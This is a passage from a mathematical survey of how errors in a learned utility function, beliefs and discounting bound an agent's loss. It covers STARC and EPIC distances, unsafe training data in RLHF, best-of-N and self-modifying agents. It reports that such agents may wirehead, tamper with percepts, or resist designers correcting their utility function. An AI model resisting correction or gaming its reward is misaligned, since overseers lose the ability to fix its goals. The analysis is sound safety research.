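Skalse and colleagues relate these distances to a quantity that is broader than the loss of a perfect planner. Let J₁(π) be the value of a policy from the start under the true utility, and J₂(π) its value under the agent's utility. Suppose that someone replaces a policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that the agent's utility rates at least as highly. The worst-case regret is the most that such a replacement can cost, as a share of everything at stake:

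worst-case regret = the largest value of [J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)] / [max J₁ − min J₁] over all pairs with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁)

If π₁ is the best policy under u* and π₂ is the best under u, the result is a perfect planner's loss divided by the range of attainable values. But the definition also covers partial improvements. Suppose three actions have true utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and u is correct except that it assigns 0.6 to the middle one. A perfect planner still takes the best action and loses nothing. But under u, taking the best action with probability 0.6 and the worst otherwise has the same value as always taking the middle action. Switching from the first policy to the second reduces the true value from 60 to 50, on a range of 0 to 100, so the worst-case regret is 0.1. Skalse and Abate's version of the STARC distance is about 0.057.

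For every STARC distance d, Skalse and colleagues prove that

L × d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × d

whenever the true utility distinguishes between policies at all. L and U are positive constants that depend on the environment, the discount factor and the choice of distance, but not on the two utility functions.

The upper bound makes a small distance sufficient for safety, so a designer who relies on the measure is never falsely reassured. A small uniform error is not sufficient when the loss is compared with what is at stake, as the reversed preferences show. The lower bound makes a small distance necessary for safety, so a large distance is never a false alarm. A small uniform error is not necessary, because halving all utilities produces a large error but no regret.

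The proof of the upper bound applies the two inequalities behind 2ε/(1 − γ) after standardising. If we divide by the gap between the best and worst values and measure the largest remaining difference, the proof gives U = 2/(1 − γ). In the example where u assigns 0.99 to both actions, the gap in true value is 2, so the standardised true utilities are 0.005 and −0.005, and the agent's are both 0. The distance is 0.005 and the bound is 2 × 0.005 × 100 = 1, so the agent could lose the whole gap of 2. It does so if it breaks the tie by choosing the worse action.

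Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances with both bounds agree up to constant factors, and conclude that one should not expect to improve much on STARC. But the factors can be large, and the theorems don't give their values, so a designer who learns that the distance is 0.05 does not yet know whether the regret could be 5 per cent or 100 per cent. The lower bound also guarantees only that some pair of policies shows regret, so a perfect planner may lose nothing even when the distance is positive, as the three actions illustrate.

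### The earlier EPIC distance

In 2020, Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It removes shaping by averaging over states and actions drawn independently from a fixed distribution, without reference to any environment. If ρ is the correlation between the two utility functions after this adjustment, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect opposition.

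EPIC comes with a regret bound of its own. Gleave and colleagues proved it for optimal policies, and Skalse and colleagues extended it to any pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁):

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (length of the true utility function) × (EPIC distance)

Here the length is again calculated from the sum of squared entries, and U is the same constant in every environment. Skalse and colleagues object that this length can be very large even when the agent has almost nothing to gain or lose.

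Suppose the next temperature reading is warm or cool with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The true utility is 0.9 after a warm reading and 0.1 after a cool one, plus 0.005 if the agent takes the better of two actions or minus 0.005 if it takes the worse. The agent's utility is the same except that it reverses the two actions. Both utilities vary mostly with the temperature, which the agent can't control, so their correlation is about 0.9997 and the EPIC distance between them is only 0.0125. But the agent always takes the worse action and loses 1, the most it could lose. A STARC distance averages over the next reading first, which removes the effect of temperature, so the distance is 1, the maximum.

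The EPIC distance between two utility functions can also be positive when they rank all policies alike in every environment. For example, suppose two functions give utility only for opening the vent in one particular state. One assigns 1 if the next reading is warm and 0.1 if it is cool, and the other does the reverse. Whatever the odds of each reading, both rank policies by how much they open the vent in that state.

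EPIC has the advantage that a designer can compute it without knowing the environment in which the agent will operate. STARC distances require at least samples of what follows each action. Uniform error can also be computed without knowing the environment, and its bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) holds in every environment.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances predict the regret of optimal policies, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measured length the same way. Using sums of absolute values to measure both size and distance raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, so theoretically equivalent distances can differ in how well they predict regret.

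In a simulated robot arm with continuous positions, the distances could only be estimated from samples. The estimates put four other reward functions in the expected order of distance from the true reward. But the estimated distance was about 0.90 for a shaped version of the true reward, whose actual distance is 0, compared with about 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. This is probably because the calculation adds up absolute values, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling. Such an estimate can show which of two learned utility functions is closer to the true one, but it can't establish that either is close.

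### Errors that are small only on average

Developers usually measure a learned utility function's average error on a set of examples, because nobody can check the function after every history. This average bounds the loss only if the examples cover everything the agent might do.

Suppose that utility depends only on which of finitely many cases a step falls into, such as a combination of state and action. Let d be the mean absolute error over the data and p the smallest probability of any case in the data. The case with the largest error ε contributes at least pε to the mean, so pε ≤ d. Hence ε ≤ d/p, and the usual bound gives

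loss ≤ 2d/(p(1 − γ))

With 1,000 equally common cases, the mean error must be no more than 0.00001 to guarantee a uniform error of 0.01.

This bound can be halved. Its factor of 2 allows for the largest error on both the best policy and the agent's policy, but a given mean error limits the total error too tightly for both to occur in full. The errors across all cases add up to at most d/p. Each case's error affects the comparison between the two policies in proportion to the difference in their discounted numbers of visits to that case, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). The loss is therefore at most d/(p(1 − γ)).

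For example, suppose the greenhouse controller has a program that floods the beds, and the program runs in only one of every 1,000 minutes that people have rated. Its true utility is 0.1, but u assigns it 0.9. In all other minutes u is exact, and the best alternative yields 0.8. The mean error over the rated minutes is then 0.0008. If the error were at most 0.0008 everywhere, the loss would be at most 0.16. But the controller can run the program every minute, and it does because 0.9 is more than 0.8. It gets a true value of 10 instead of 80, a loss of 70.

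The correct calculation gives ε ≤ 0.0008/0.001 = 0.8 and a loss of at most 80 by the closer count. If u assigned 0.8 to flooding, the two options would tie, the mean error would be 0.0007 and the bound would be exactly 70, so the bound would not hold with a smaller constant.

### Safe and unsafe training data

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term error-regret mismatch for cases like the flooded beds, where the learned utility has a low error on the data but the policy that maximises it has a large regret. Regret here is the loss divided by the gap between the best and worst attainable values. The paper calls a data distribution safe, for a given mean error and regret limit, if every utility function within that mean error leads to a regret below the limit.

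Some of their results are reassuring. As Lukas Fluri explains in an online summary, if the data give every combination of state and action a positive probability, then some positive mean error is small enough to make them safe. A sufficient condition, in the notation used here, is

d < (1 − γ)/√2 × p × (largest acceptable loss)

This is the guarantee derived above with √2 in place of 2 or 1, and Fluri and colleagues prove that it is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. When p is small, the guarantee requires a very small mean error. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common combinations, so p = 0.0001, with γ = 0.99 and policies that range in value from 0 to 100. To guarantee a loss of less than 2, the mean error must be below about 0.0000014. Real tasks have far more combinations, and the data never cover them equally, so p is even smaller.

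If the permitted mean error is instead fixed at d, many data distributions are unsafe. Suppose some policy has an unacceptable regret, and all the situations it ever visits make up less than a share d of the data. A utility function can then assign the highest possible utility to all of these situations. With utilities between 0 and 1, this adds less than d to the mean error and makes the bad policy optimal.

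Collecting different data may not help, because every possible data distribution can be unsafe. Suppose the permitted mean error is 0.01 and the controller has 100 bad settings, each of which it could use for ever. Their shares of the data add up to at most 1, so at least one setting has a share of 0.01 or less. A utility function can overrate that setting without exceeding the permitted error.

Fluri and colleagues also show that a data distribution is safe exactly when it satisfies a finite list of linear inequalities. These inequalities depend on the true utility function and the environment, so checking them is practical only in small examples where both are known.

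### Penalties for departing from familiar behaviour

Developers often try to prevent such failures by regularisation, in which the agent maximises its value under u minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy. A common penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single choice, the probability of each option under the best policy is then proportional to its reference probability times exp(u/λ).

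The penalty protects the agent from moderate overrating but fails when the overrating is large enough. Suppose the reference policy floods the beds with probability 0.001 and otherwise takes the option worth 0.8, and let λ = 0.1. If u assigns 1 to flooding, the regularised agent floods with probability of only about 0.007. If u assigns 2, it floods with probability of more than 0.99, although the mean error over the reference policy's choices is only 0.0019.

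The theorems for regularised agents likewise give both a guarantee and a limit. If the data cover every case and the reference policy is not already optimal for the true utility with the penalty included, a small enough mean error guarantees that the agent does better than the reference policy. But for any fixed mean error and any finite penalty weight, the data are unsafe if the behaviour of some worst policy is rare enough in them. It must be rarer than in the case without a penalty, because the error in u must make that behaviour look good enough to outweigh the penalty.

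This negative result relies on learned utilities having no upper limit. If the designer restricts u to values between 0 and 1, flooding can exceed the best alternative by at most 0.2, and the penalty in the example is large enough.

Fluri and colleagues extend the result to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a utility function on people's choices between pairs of answers from a language model, then train the model to maximise it with a KL penalty. The data are unsafe if every question has a bad answer that the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give. Fluri gives the example of a harmful answer in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such an answer would almost never appear in the data, so the learned utility function could give it a high value with almost no increase in average error.

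Training will not necessarily produce this mistake. Safety is defined in terms of the worst utility function that fits the data well enough, whereas a learning algorithm may generalise correctly from ordinary harmful answers to strangely formatted ones. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does much better than the worst case, and he calls the results weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes uses.

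### Between the average and the maximum

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses an error measure that connects the average error with the uniform error. The paper studies best-of-N, a simple way to improve a language model's answers. The model writes N answers to a question, a learned utility function scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The soft version picks one of the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βu), where u is the answer's score, so a larger β favours high scores more strongly.

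Their measure of the error is

(1/β) × ln E[exp(β(u* − u)²)]

where E averages over the answers the model normally gives. As β approaches 0, this becomes the mean squared error. As β grows without limit, it becomes the square of the uniform error, because the largest error dominates the average. For the controller's utility function, which is wrong by 0.8 in one case in 1,000 and otherwise exact, the square root of the measure is:

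| β | Square root of the error measure |
|---|---|
| 0 (mean square) | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.76 |
| no limit (uniform error) | 0.8 |

Aminian and colleagues multiply this root mean square error by coverage terms, which are larger the more rarely the model gives the answers that u rates highest and those that are truly best. If the answers that u rates highest have a total probability of q, the factor for them is 1/√q. Flooding has q = 0.001, so the factor is about 31.6. Multiplying it by the average error of 0.025 gives 0.8, which is exactly how much u overrates flooding. The product is therefore a limit on u's error for the option that the agent picks.

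Their bound for ordinary best-of-N uses the uniform error and the coverage terms together. With very many samples it approaches

(uniform error) × (1/√q + 1/√q*)

where q* is the total probability of the truly best answers. Since q and q* are at most 1, this is never smaller than 2ε, the bound for a single choice without any coverage terms. Coverage is useful with an average error, but here it adds nothing.

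The number of samples also limits how strongly the agent optimises. With ten samples, the flooding option has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing at least once, so picking the highest score rarely does harm. With 1,000 samples, the chance is about 63 per cent, and the expected loss from a single choice rises from 0.007 to 0.44. Aminian and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a one-billion-parameter language model and a weak learned utility function, using another language model as the judge of true quality. Performance fell when N became large, but it fell less with the soft version.

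### When the average error consists of harmless differences

Average error also counts differences that affect no decision. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study learners that must choose from a limited class of utility functions. They define misspecification as the mean squared error of the best function in the class. This error may come entirely from a term that depends on the situation but not on the action, and such a term cannot change which action is best.

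Minimising the squared error of individual ratings can mislead the learner. Suppose two actions have true utilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the learner can choose between only two utility functions. The first assigns the actions 0.1 and 0, which are both too low by 0.8 but have the right difference. The second assigns them 0.8 and 0.9, which are each off by only 0.1 but in the wrong order. A learner that minimises the squared error of individual ratings chooses the second function, and the agent takes the worse action. A learner that fits the differences between pairs of ratings chooses the first, and the agent takes the better action.

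Lee and colleagues prove that such failures can persist however many situations the learner observes. In their example, a learner that learns from individual ratings incurs a loss with high probability. If it learns from differences instead, its chance of any loss shrinks exponentially as it observes more situations.

Learning from individual ratings did better than learning from differences in simulations without the harmless term, where the data seldom contained two actions of different true utility in the same situation. In a test with answers from a language model, learning from differences gave lower regret under all three sources of ratings once there were at least 64 rated answers per question. With 512 answers, it reduced regret by between 9.7 and 24 per cent.

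These successes depend on the assumption that some function in the class captures the differences between actions exactly. Lee and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound for the case where the class may only approximate the true utility. For any method of choosing a function from the data, there is some problem on which the method cannot do better than that bound.

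## What the bound says about the distant future

The bound 2ε/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. With ε = 0.01, it is 2 at γ = 0.99, 20 at γ = 0.999 and 200 at γ = 0.9999. The maximum discounted utility an agent can obtain grows just as fast, so the larger bound does not mean that patient agents make worse mistakes.

### From a discounted total to an average per step

Multiplying every value by 1 − γ removes this effect. The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so the rescaled total is a weighted average of the utilities at each step. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses this rescaling to replace an undiscounted problem with a discounted one that is easier to solve. On the new scale, the loss is at most 2ε for every discount factor, or 0.02 in the running example.

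An agent that maximises its long-run average utility also loses at most 2ε per step on average. A policy's average utility under u differs from its average under u* by at most ε over any number of steps, and so also in the long run. The bound then follows from the same comparison of policies as before. In the two-action example, the agent can lose exactly 2ε by always taking action 0 and averaging 0.98 instead of 1.

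However, a long-run average may not exist. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a stream of rewards that is 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on. The average of these rewards keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The bound of 2ε still holds if one instead uses the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, but there may be no best policy.

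Another of Hutter's examples shows what can go wrong as γ approaches 1, even when the agent's utility function is exactly right. An agent earns nothing until it acts, and if it first acts at step k, it receives a single reward of (k − 1)/k. With γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 are equally good and better than any other. With γ = 0.999, the best step is 32. As γ approaches 1, the best step moves ever later, so the limiting policy is to wait for ever and earn nothing.

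This cannot happen in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that every such environment has a critical discount factor above which the same policy is always best. As γ approaches 1, the rescaled value of any fixed policy also approaches its long-run average. But the critical discount factor depends on the environment, and they note that it is hard to determine.

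### A course that ends after 458 steps

A choice can have a small discounted loss and still lead to permanent disaster. Suppose the greenhouse controller must choose between two fertilisers at the first step and cannot switch later. Course A keeps the soil healthy and yields a true utility of 1 at every step for ever. Course B works just as well for n steps, then ruins the soil and yields 0 from then on. The agent's utility function is 0.01 too low at every step of course A. For course B, it is correct for the first n steps and 0.01 too high after that.

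Under u, course A is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99. The good steps of course B are worth 100(1 − γⁿ), and the steps after the ruin appear to be worth 0.01 × 100γⁿ = γⁿ. Together this makes

V_u(B) = 100(1 − γⁿ) + γⁿ = 100 − 99γⁿ

The agent prefers course B if this is more than 99, which means γⁿ < 1/99. Taking logarithms gives n > ln 99/(−ln 0.99), or about 457.2, so 458 good steps are enough.

With n = 458, course B appears to be worth 99.008. Its true value is 98.998, compared with 100 for course A, so the agent loses about 1.002, roughly half of what the bound allows. But if each step is a minute, nothing will grow in the greenhouse after seven hours and 38 minutes. The discounted loss is small because all the later steps together carry only about 1 per cent of the total weight. If utility is counted without discounting, the agent loses 9,542 units in the first 10,000 steps, and the long-run average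 falls from 1 to 0.

A more accurate utility function delays the ruin, but not by much. For a general error ε, the agent prefers course B when γⁿ < ε/(1 − ε). The smallest number of good steps that satisfies this is:

| Uniform error ε | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44 | 458 | 4,593 |
| 0.001 | 66 | 688 | 6,904 |
| 0.0001 | 88 | 917 | 9,206 |

Making the utility function a hundred times more accurate only doubles the time before the ruin, while making the effective horizon ten times as long multiplies that time by about ten.

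A slightly more patient agent, with γ = 0.9901 instead of 0.99, would save the greenhouse by choosing course A over a course B with 458 good steps. But it would still choose B if the soil lasted slightly longer. Hutter points out more generally that for every effective horizon, some task requires a longer one.

The bound gives some protection in the near future. If the agent gains nothing in the meantime, a permanent drop from 1 to 0 after n steps reduces total discounted utility by 100γⁿ. This exceeds the bound of 2 for every n below 390, so a perfect planner with ε = 0.01 cannot choose a course that brings such a drop sooner than that.

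If the agent does gain something in the meantime, the drop can come earlier, even with a perfect utility function. Suppose course A yields 0.9 at every step, and course B yields 1 for 230 steps and 0 afterwards. Under the true utility function, the discounted value of A is 90 and that of B is about 90.09. An agent with the correct utility function therefore chooses B, and its loss is 0. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, note that even the policy with the highest discounted value can fall behind by an amount that grows in proportion to time, if the environment does not let the agent recover.

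Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care a hundred times less about everything after step 458, they should accept course B for a gain of slightly more than 1 now. But if they discount only because long-term planning is too hard to compute, which Tětek and colleagues consider likely, the discounted loss does not measure what they care about.

### Giving weight to both the present and the future

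Economists have the same difficulty with climate policy and nuclear waste, where the costs come now and the benefits perhaps a century later. Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, calls a criterion a "dictatorship of the present" if it disregards the utility of every generation after some point. She shows that the discounted sum is a dictatorship of the present for any discount factor, because the total weight of all generations after a given date approaches zero as that date moves further away. The long-run average is a dictatorship of the future because it ignores any finite number of generations, so an agent that maximises it could waste the first million steps without lowering the average.

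Chichilnisky proposes adding the two kinds of criterion. For example, an agent could maximise half the rescaled discounted sum plus half the long-run average. An error of ε per step changes each half by at most ε/2, so the loss is still at most 2ε on a scale from 0 to 1. Under u, course A now scores 0.99 and course B about 0.50, so the agent correctly chooses A.

However, this combination can leave an agent without a best policy. Suppose the greenhouse yields 0.5 a minute, and rebuilding it would stop all growth for 200 minutes but then raise the yield to 0.6 permanently. Rebuilding at once scores 0.34 and never rebuilding scores 0.5. Rebuilding after 1,000 minutes scores almost 0.55, and rebuilding any later scores slightly more. An agent that reconsiders every minute will put off rebuilding forever. The bound of 2ε assumes that the agent follows a best policy, so it does not apply here.

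### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent may also change over a long period. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that can rewrite itself becomes less aligned with the true utility over time. They conclude that the misalignment does not grow if the agent has a wrong utility function but plans perfectly. The greatest possible loss is 2ε/(1 − γ) at every time step.

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action combines something the agent does in the world with the choice of the policy that will select its next action. To stay as it is, the agent chooses its current policy again. Because the agent can make any change at any time, the results also cover agents with more limited abilities.

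Whether an agent keeps its utility function depends on how it evaluates changes to it. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If the program evaluates the future with whatever utility function it will have then, it makes the change and stops trying to win at chess. If it doesn't predict that a change will affect its later moves, it is indifferent to making it and may damage itself by accident. If it predicts the effects and evaluates them with its current utility function, it leaves the function alone because its future self would win fewer games.

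Everitt and colleagues prove in their Theorem 16 that an agent of this last type makes only harmless changes. Suppose it considers a policy that would act badly, by its current utility, after one of the possible next percepts. Every percept has a positive probability, so adopting this policy would give the agent less expected utility than keeping the old one, and a perfect planner rejects it. Repeating the argument at each step shows that every policy the agent adopts is optimal under the original u in the situations it actually reaches, though a new policy may act badly after histories that the agent's own choices rule out. The agent thus remains a perfect planner for u, and the bound on utility errors applies at every step.

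The theorem needs several assumptions besides perfect planning:

- The utility function and the agent's beliefs must not depend on the changes themselves. If a supplier sold cheaper heat only to controllers that had rewritten their goals, the agent might have a good reason to rewrite its own.
- Only the agent can change its policy or utility function. The model leaves out designers who intervene, as well as accidents and attacks.
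- The agent must know what each change would do. Everitt and colleagues leave agents that have to learn this for later work.

The theorem also does not rule out the chess program tampering with the game to receive winning results without playing well. Such tampering would change the program's percepts but not its utility function.

An error in the utility function may persist even if it cannot grow. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent of this type will resist designers who want to correct its utility function, and that an agent whose utility function changes as it learns may rewrite itself to stop learning. The bound on utility errors limits how much the agent would give up to prevent a correction. The bound is symmetric in u and u*, so a perfect planner for u* loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) when measured by u. In the running example, the agent would therefore sacrifice at most 2 units of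 its own discounted utility to avoid having u replaced by u*.

Current AI systems do not meet these assumptions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, describes the theorems as conditional results for idealised agents. It says it is an open question whether goals survive when a system based on a language model repeatedly revises the mechanism that produces its revisions. A system that learns from data can also fail for reasons unrelated to its goals. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that certain general guarantees of successful learning survive self-modification only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of the models the agent can switch to, which a good objective alone does not provide.

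### Planning errors that grow over time

Imperfect planners can get much worse. Suppose the agent's utility function is exactly right, but its plan falls short of the best one by up to η in discounted utility, as judged from the first step. If the agent expects to lose an amount x from step t onwards, this counts as γ^(t−1)x at the first step. That cannot be more than η, so

expected loss at step t ≤ η/γ^(t−1)

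The loss also cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent can earn. This is the upper limit in Theorem 7 of Tětek and colleagues. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, it increases by about 1 per cent a step and doubles every 69 steps:

| Step | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 101 | 0.27 |
| 301 | 2.0 |
| 501 | 15.2 |
| 689 and later | 100 |

An agent's shortfall can therefore grow from a thousandth of the maximum to the maximum in about 690 steps. Heavier discounting allows faster growth. With γ = 0.9, an initial shortfall of 0.1 can grow to the maximum of 10 in about 45 steps.

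Tětek and colleagues show that this can happen with a sequence of policies, each of which hands over to the next. Action 1 yields 1 and action 0 yields 0. With the numbers above, the first 688 policies take action 1 and all later ones take action 0. Measured from the first step, the total discounted loss is 100 × 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or about 0.099, which is within the permitted 0.1. From step 689 on, the agent earns 0 at every step when it could earn 1.

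The theorem limits only the average loss over possible percepts, so an unlucky agent can fail much sooner. Suppose one first percept has probability 0.001, and after seeing it the agent switches to a policy that earns 0 instead of 1 at every step, forever. Its total discounted loss from the second step onwards is then 100, but the expected loss at the first step is only 0.001 × 0.99 × 100 = 0.099.

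A wrong utility function can also leave an agent 2 short of the best plan under u*, but this shortfall does not grow in the same way, because the agent chooses the best policy under the same utility function at every step. If we knew only that an agent's plan was within 2 of the best at the start, Theorem 7 would allow its loss to reach 100 by step 391. A utility error of at most 0.01 limits the loss to 2 at every step.

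Game theorists make a similar distinction for players who choose almost optimally. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, require each player's actions to be within ε of the best response after every history, evaluated at that moment. This condition is stronger than Roy Radner's earlier one, which evaluates the shortfall from the start of the game. Theorem 7 assumes only that the agent does nearly as well as possible from the start, so its assumptions allow very bad choices later.

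Self-modification is therefore not the only way for performance to decline. Tětek and colleagues suppose that an agent that cannot rewrite itself keeps its initial accuracy. But a policy in this model can depend on the date, so a single fixed policy can take action 1 for 688 steps and action 0 afterwards. To exclude this, we have to assume that the agent plans almost perfectly at every history, and such an agent does not get worse even if it can rewrite itself.

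### Losses that no longer count

The claim that misalignment does not grow depends on how one measures it. Loss is measured only against what is still attainable, so it excludes any option the agent has already destroyed, as in the wrong tomatoes example.

Course B shows how much this can leave out. Once the controller has applied the fertiliser, no policy can save the soil, so its loss is 0 from the second step on. The table compares this with how far the greenhouse's future falls short of what it would have been under course A, discounted to the step in question:

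| Step | Loss against what is still attainable | Shortfall against course A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 301 | 0 | 20.4 |
| 459 | 0 | 100 |

The shortfall in the last column grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, the same rate as in the worst case for an imperfect planner. Tětek and colleagues chose their measure with the people alive at that later time in mind, but anyone who depends on the greenhouse at step 459 gets nothing even though the agent's loss is 0.

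Leike and colleagues describe the same problem for agents that learn about an unknown environment. Once such an agent falls into a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so each counts as optimal. They exclude traps with a condition called recoverability. Suppose one agent acts as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the best policy, while another follows the best policy from the start. In a recoverable environment, the difference between their expected values from step t onwards shrinks to zero as t increases.

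Under this condition, the bound on utility errors does limit losses in the distant future. The agent's rescaled loss relative to the best value still attainable is at most 2ε, and its earlier mistakes eventually make almost no difference to that value. A lemma by Leike and colleagues converts this into a limit on undiscounted loss, which averages at most 2ε per step in the long run. In the simplest case, where nothing the agent does affects the best value it can attain later, the lemma limits the undiscounted loss over the first 10,000 steps of the running example to about 607, compared with 9,542 for Course B.

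Leike and colleagues point out that recoverability is a strong condition when the discount factor is constant. Suppose the controller can always restore a ruined greenhouse, but this takes 50 minutes during which nothing grows. With γ = 0.99, those 50 minutes are worth 39.5 per cent of the total discounted utility, however late the repair happens. The difference therefore never shrinks to zero. The same argument guarantees only that the average loss is at most about 0.415 per step. For the difference to shrink, repairs must become faster over time or the agent must become more far-sighted as it ages.

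## Utility errors compared with errors of belief and of discounting

An agent with the right utility function can still predict the effects of its actions wrongly, or care less about the future than its designers do. Tětek and colleagues bound the loss from each of these errors for an agent that plans perfectly in every other respect. With a correct discount factor of 0.99, when the most an agent can earn is 100, the bounds are:

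| What the agent gets wrong | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| Utility off by up to 0.01 after every history | 2 |
| Discount factor of 0.98 instead of 0.99 | 41.7 |
| Probabilities off by up to 0.01 at every step | 99.5 |

The three errors have different units, so 0.01 may be easy to achieve for one and hard for another.

### How errors of belief compound

The error in a belief is its total variation distance from the correct belief, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two beliefs assign to any set of next percepts. Suppose the next percept is either a warm reading or a cool one. If the warm reading has probability 0.70 and the agent believes 0.69, the error is 0.01.

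A utility error of 0.01 changes the score of the hundredth minute by at most 0.01, whatever happened in the first 99. A belief error can put the greenhouse in a completely different condition by then. Tětek and colleagues compare a future drawn from the agent's belief with one drawn from the correct belief, matching the two as closely as possible. At each step, the two futures diverge with probability at most ε, and once they diverge they may differ completely. The probability that they still agree after t steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. For ε = 0.01, this lower bound is 37 per cent after 100 steps and 5 per cent after 300.

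Where the futures differ, the agent's forecast of its utility can be wrong by a full unit. Adding up the discounted errors and doubling the result, because the agent compares two policies, gives Theorem 11:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

In the running example this is 200 − 100.5 = 99.5, about 50 times the bound for utility errors. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 2 would require a belief error of at most about 0.0001.

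For example, suppose a boiler yields a utility of 1 for every minute it survives and 0 after it breaks. It never breaks on the low setting and breaks with probability 0.02 a minute on the high setting, but the agent believes the probability is 0.01 on both. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer either setting and may choose the high one, which is worth 32.9, when the low one is worth 100. It would then lose 67.1. Tětek and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the bound is at most twice the largest possible loss.

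In fact the bound can be exact. Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, had already proved the same bound, with an example that reaches its undiscounted version for tasks of limited length. A discounted version of their example has two greenhouses. The north house yields 0.99 a minute and has a 1 per cent chance each minute of an upgrade, after which it yields 1 for ever. The south house always yields 0. The agent wrongly believes that the north house has a 1 per cent chance each minute of closing for good, and that the south house has a 1 per cent chance of the upgrade. Both then appear to be worth 49.75. If the agent chooses the south house, it gets 0 instead of 99.5. (The model does not allow probabilities of exactly 0, but tiny positive ones give almost the same loss.)

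The figure of 99.5 assumes that the utility of a step does not depend on the percept that arrives at that step. If it does, even the first step is uncertain, and the bound becomes

2/(1 − γ) − 2(1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

This is 100.5 in the running example, which is more than the agent could lose. The calculation in Lemma 17 of Tětek and colleagues leads to this second form, but its last line omits the factor (1 − ε). The first form is right for the usual reinforcement learning model, in which a reward depends on the current state and action.

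Random errors also do more harm in beliefs than in utilities. In Theorem 12, each believed probability is too high or too low by ε at random, except where the error would push it below 0 or above 1. For an example similar to the boiler, the theorem gives an expected loss of about 11, compared with 0.5 for random utility errors in Theorem 10.

### Percentage errors in beliefs

Tětek and colleagues claim that the bound in Theorem 11 is at most four times the largest possible loss when errors are relative, meaning that the believed probability of every percept must be within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one. If so, some agent in the running example would lose at least 24.9.

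However, their example does not satisfy their definition. In terms of the boiler, the agent assigns a probability of about 0.01 to a breakdown on the low setting when the true probability is 0, and no percentage error can turn 0 into 0.01.

The largest possible loss is in fact much smaller. If every probability is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one, the KL divergence between the two beliefs is at most ε²/2 per step, and so at most tε²/2 over t steps. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the total variation distance after t steps to ε√t/2. After 100 steps this is 0.05, whereas an absolute error of 0.01 allows 0.63. Adding up the discounted errors and doubling them gives

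loss ≤ ε/(1 − γ)^(3/2)

In the running example, the agent loses at most 10, which is five times the bound for utility errors but a tenth of the bound for absolute errors of belief. Unlike a small relative error, a small absolute error can lead the agent to assign zero probability to a rare disaster.

### The simulation lemma

For a model with a utility error of ε and a belief error of b, the original simulation lemma limits the error in the value of any one policy to

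ε/(1 − γ) + γb/(1 − γ)²

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) still uses this form. With γ = 0.99, b = 0.01 and no utility error, the limit is 99. Comparing two policies doubles this to 198, nearly twice the most an agent can earn.

Lobel and Parr explain that the old lemma is so loose because its proof assumes that the model can misplace a further share b of the total probability at every step. With b = 0.01, the misplaced probability assumed in the proof equals the total after 100 steps and twice the total after 200.

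They avoid this by tracking the overlap between the two distributions, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If one model gives warm and cool readings probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the other gives 0.69 and 0.31, the overlap is 0.69 + 0.30 = 0.99. At least a share 1 − b of the overlap remains after each step, so with b = 0.01, at least 13 per cent remains after 200 steps.

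Outside the overlap, the error in utility can be as large as 1. Inside it, both models reach the same situations with the same probability, so only the utility error ε matters. After t transitions, the expected utility is therefore off by at most 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − b)ᵗ. Adding up the discounted errors gives

|difference in value| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − b))

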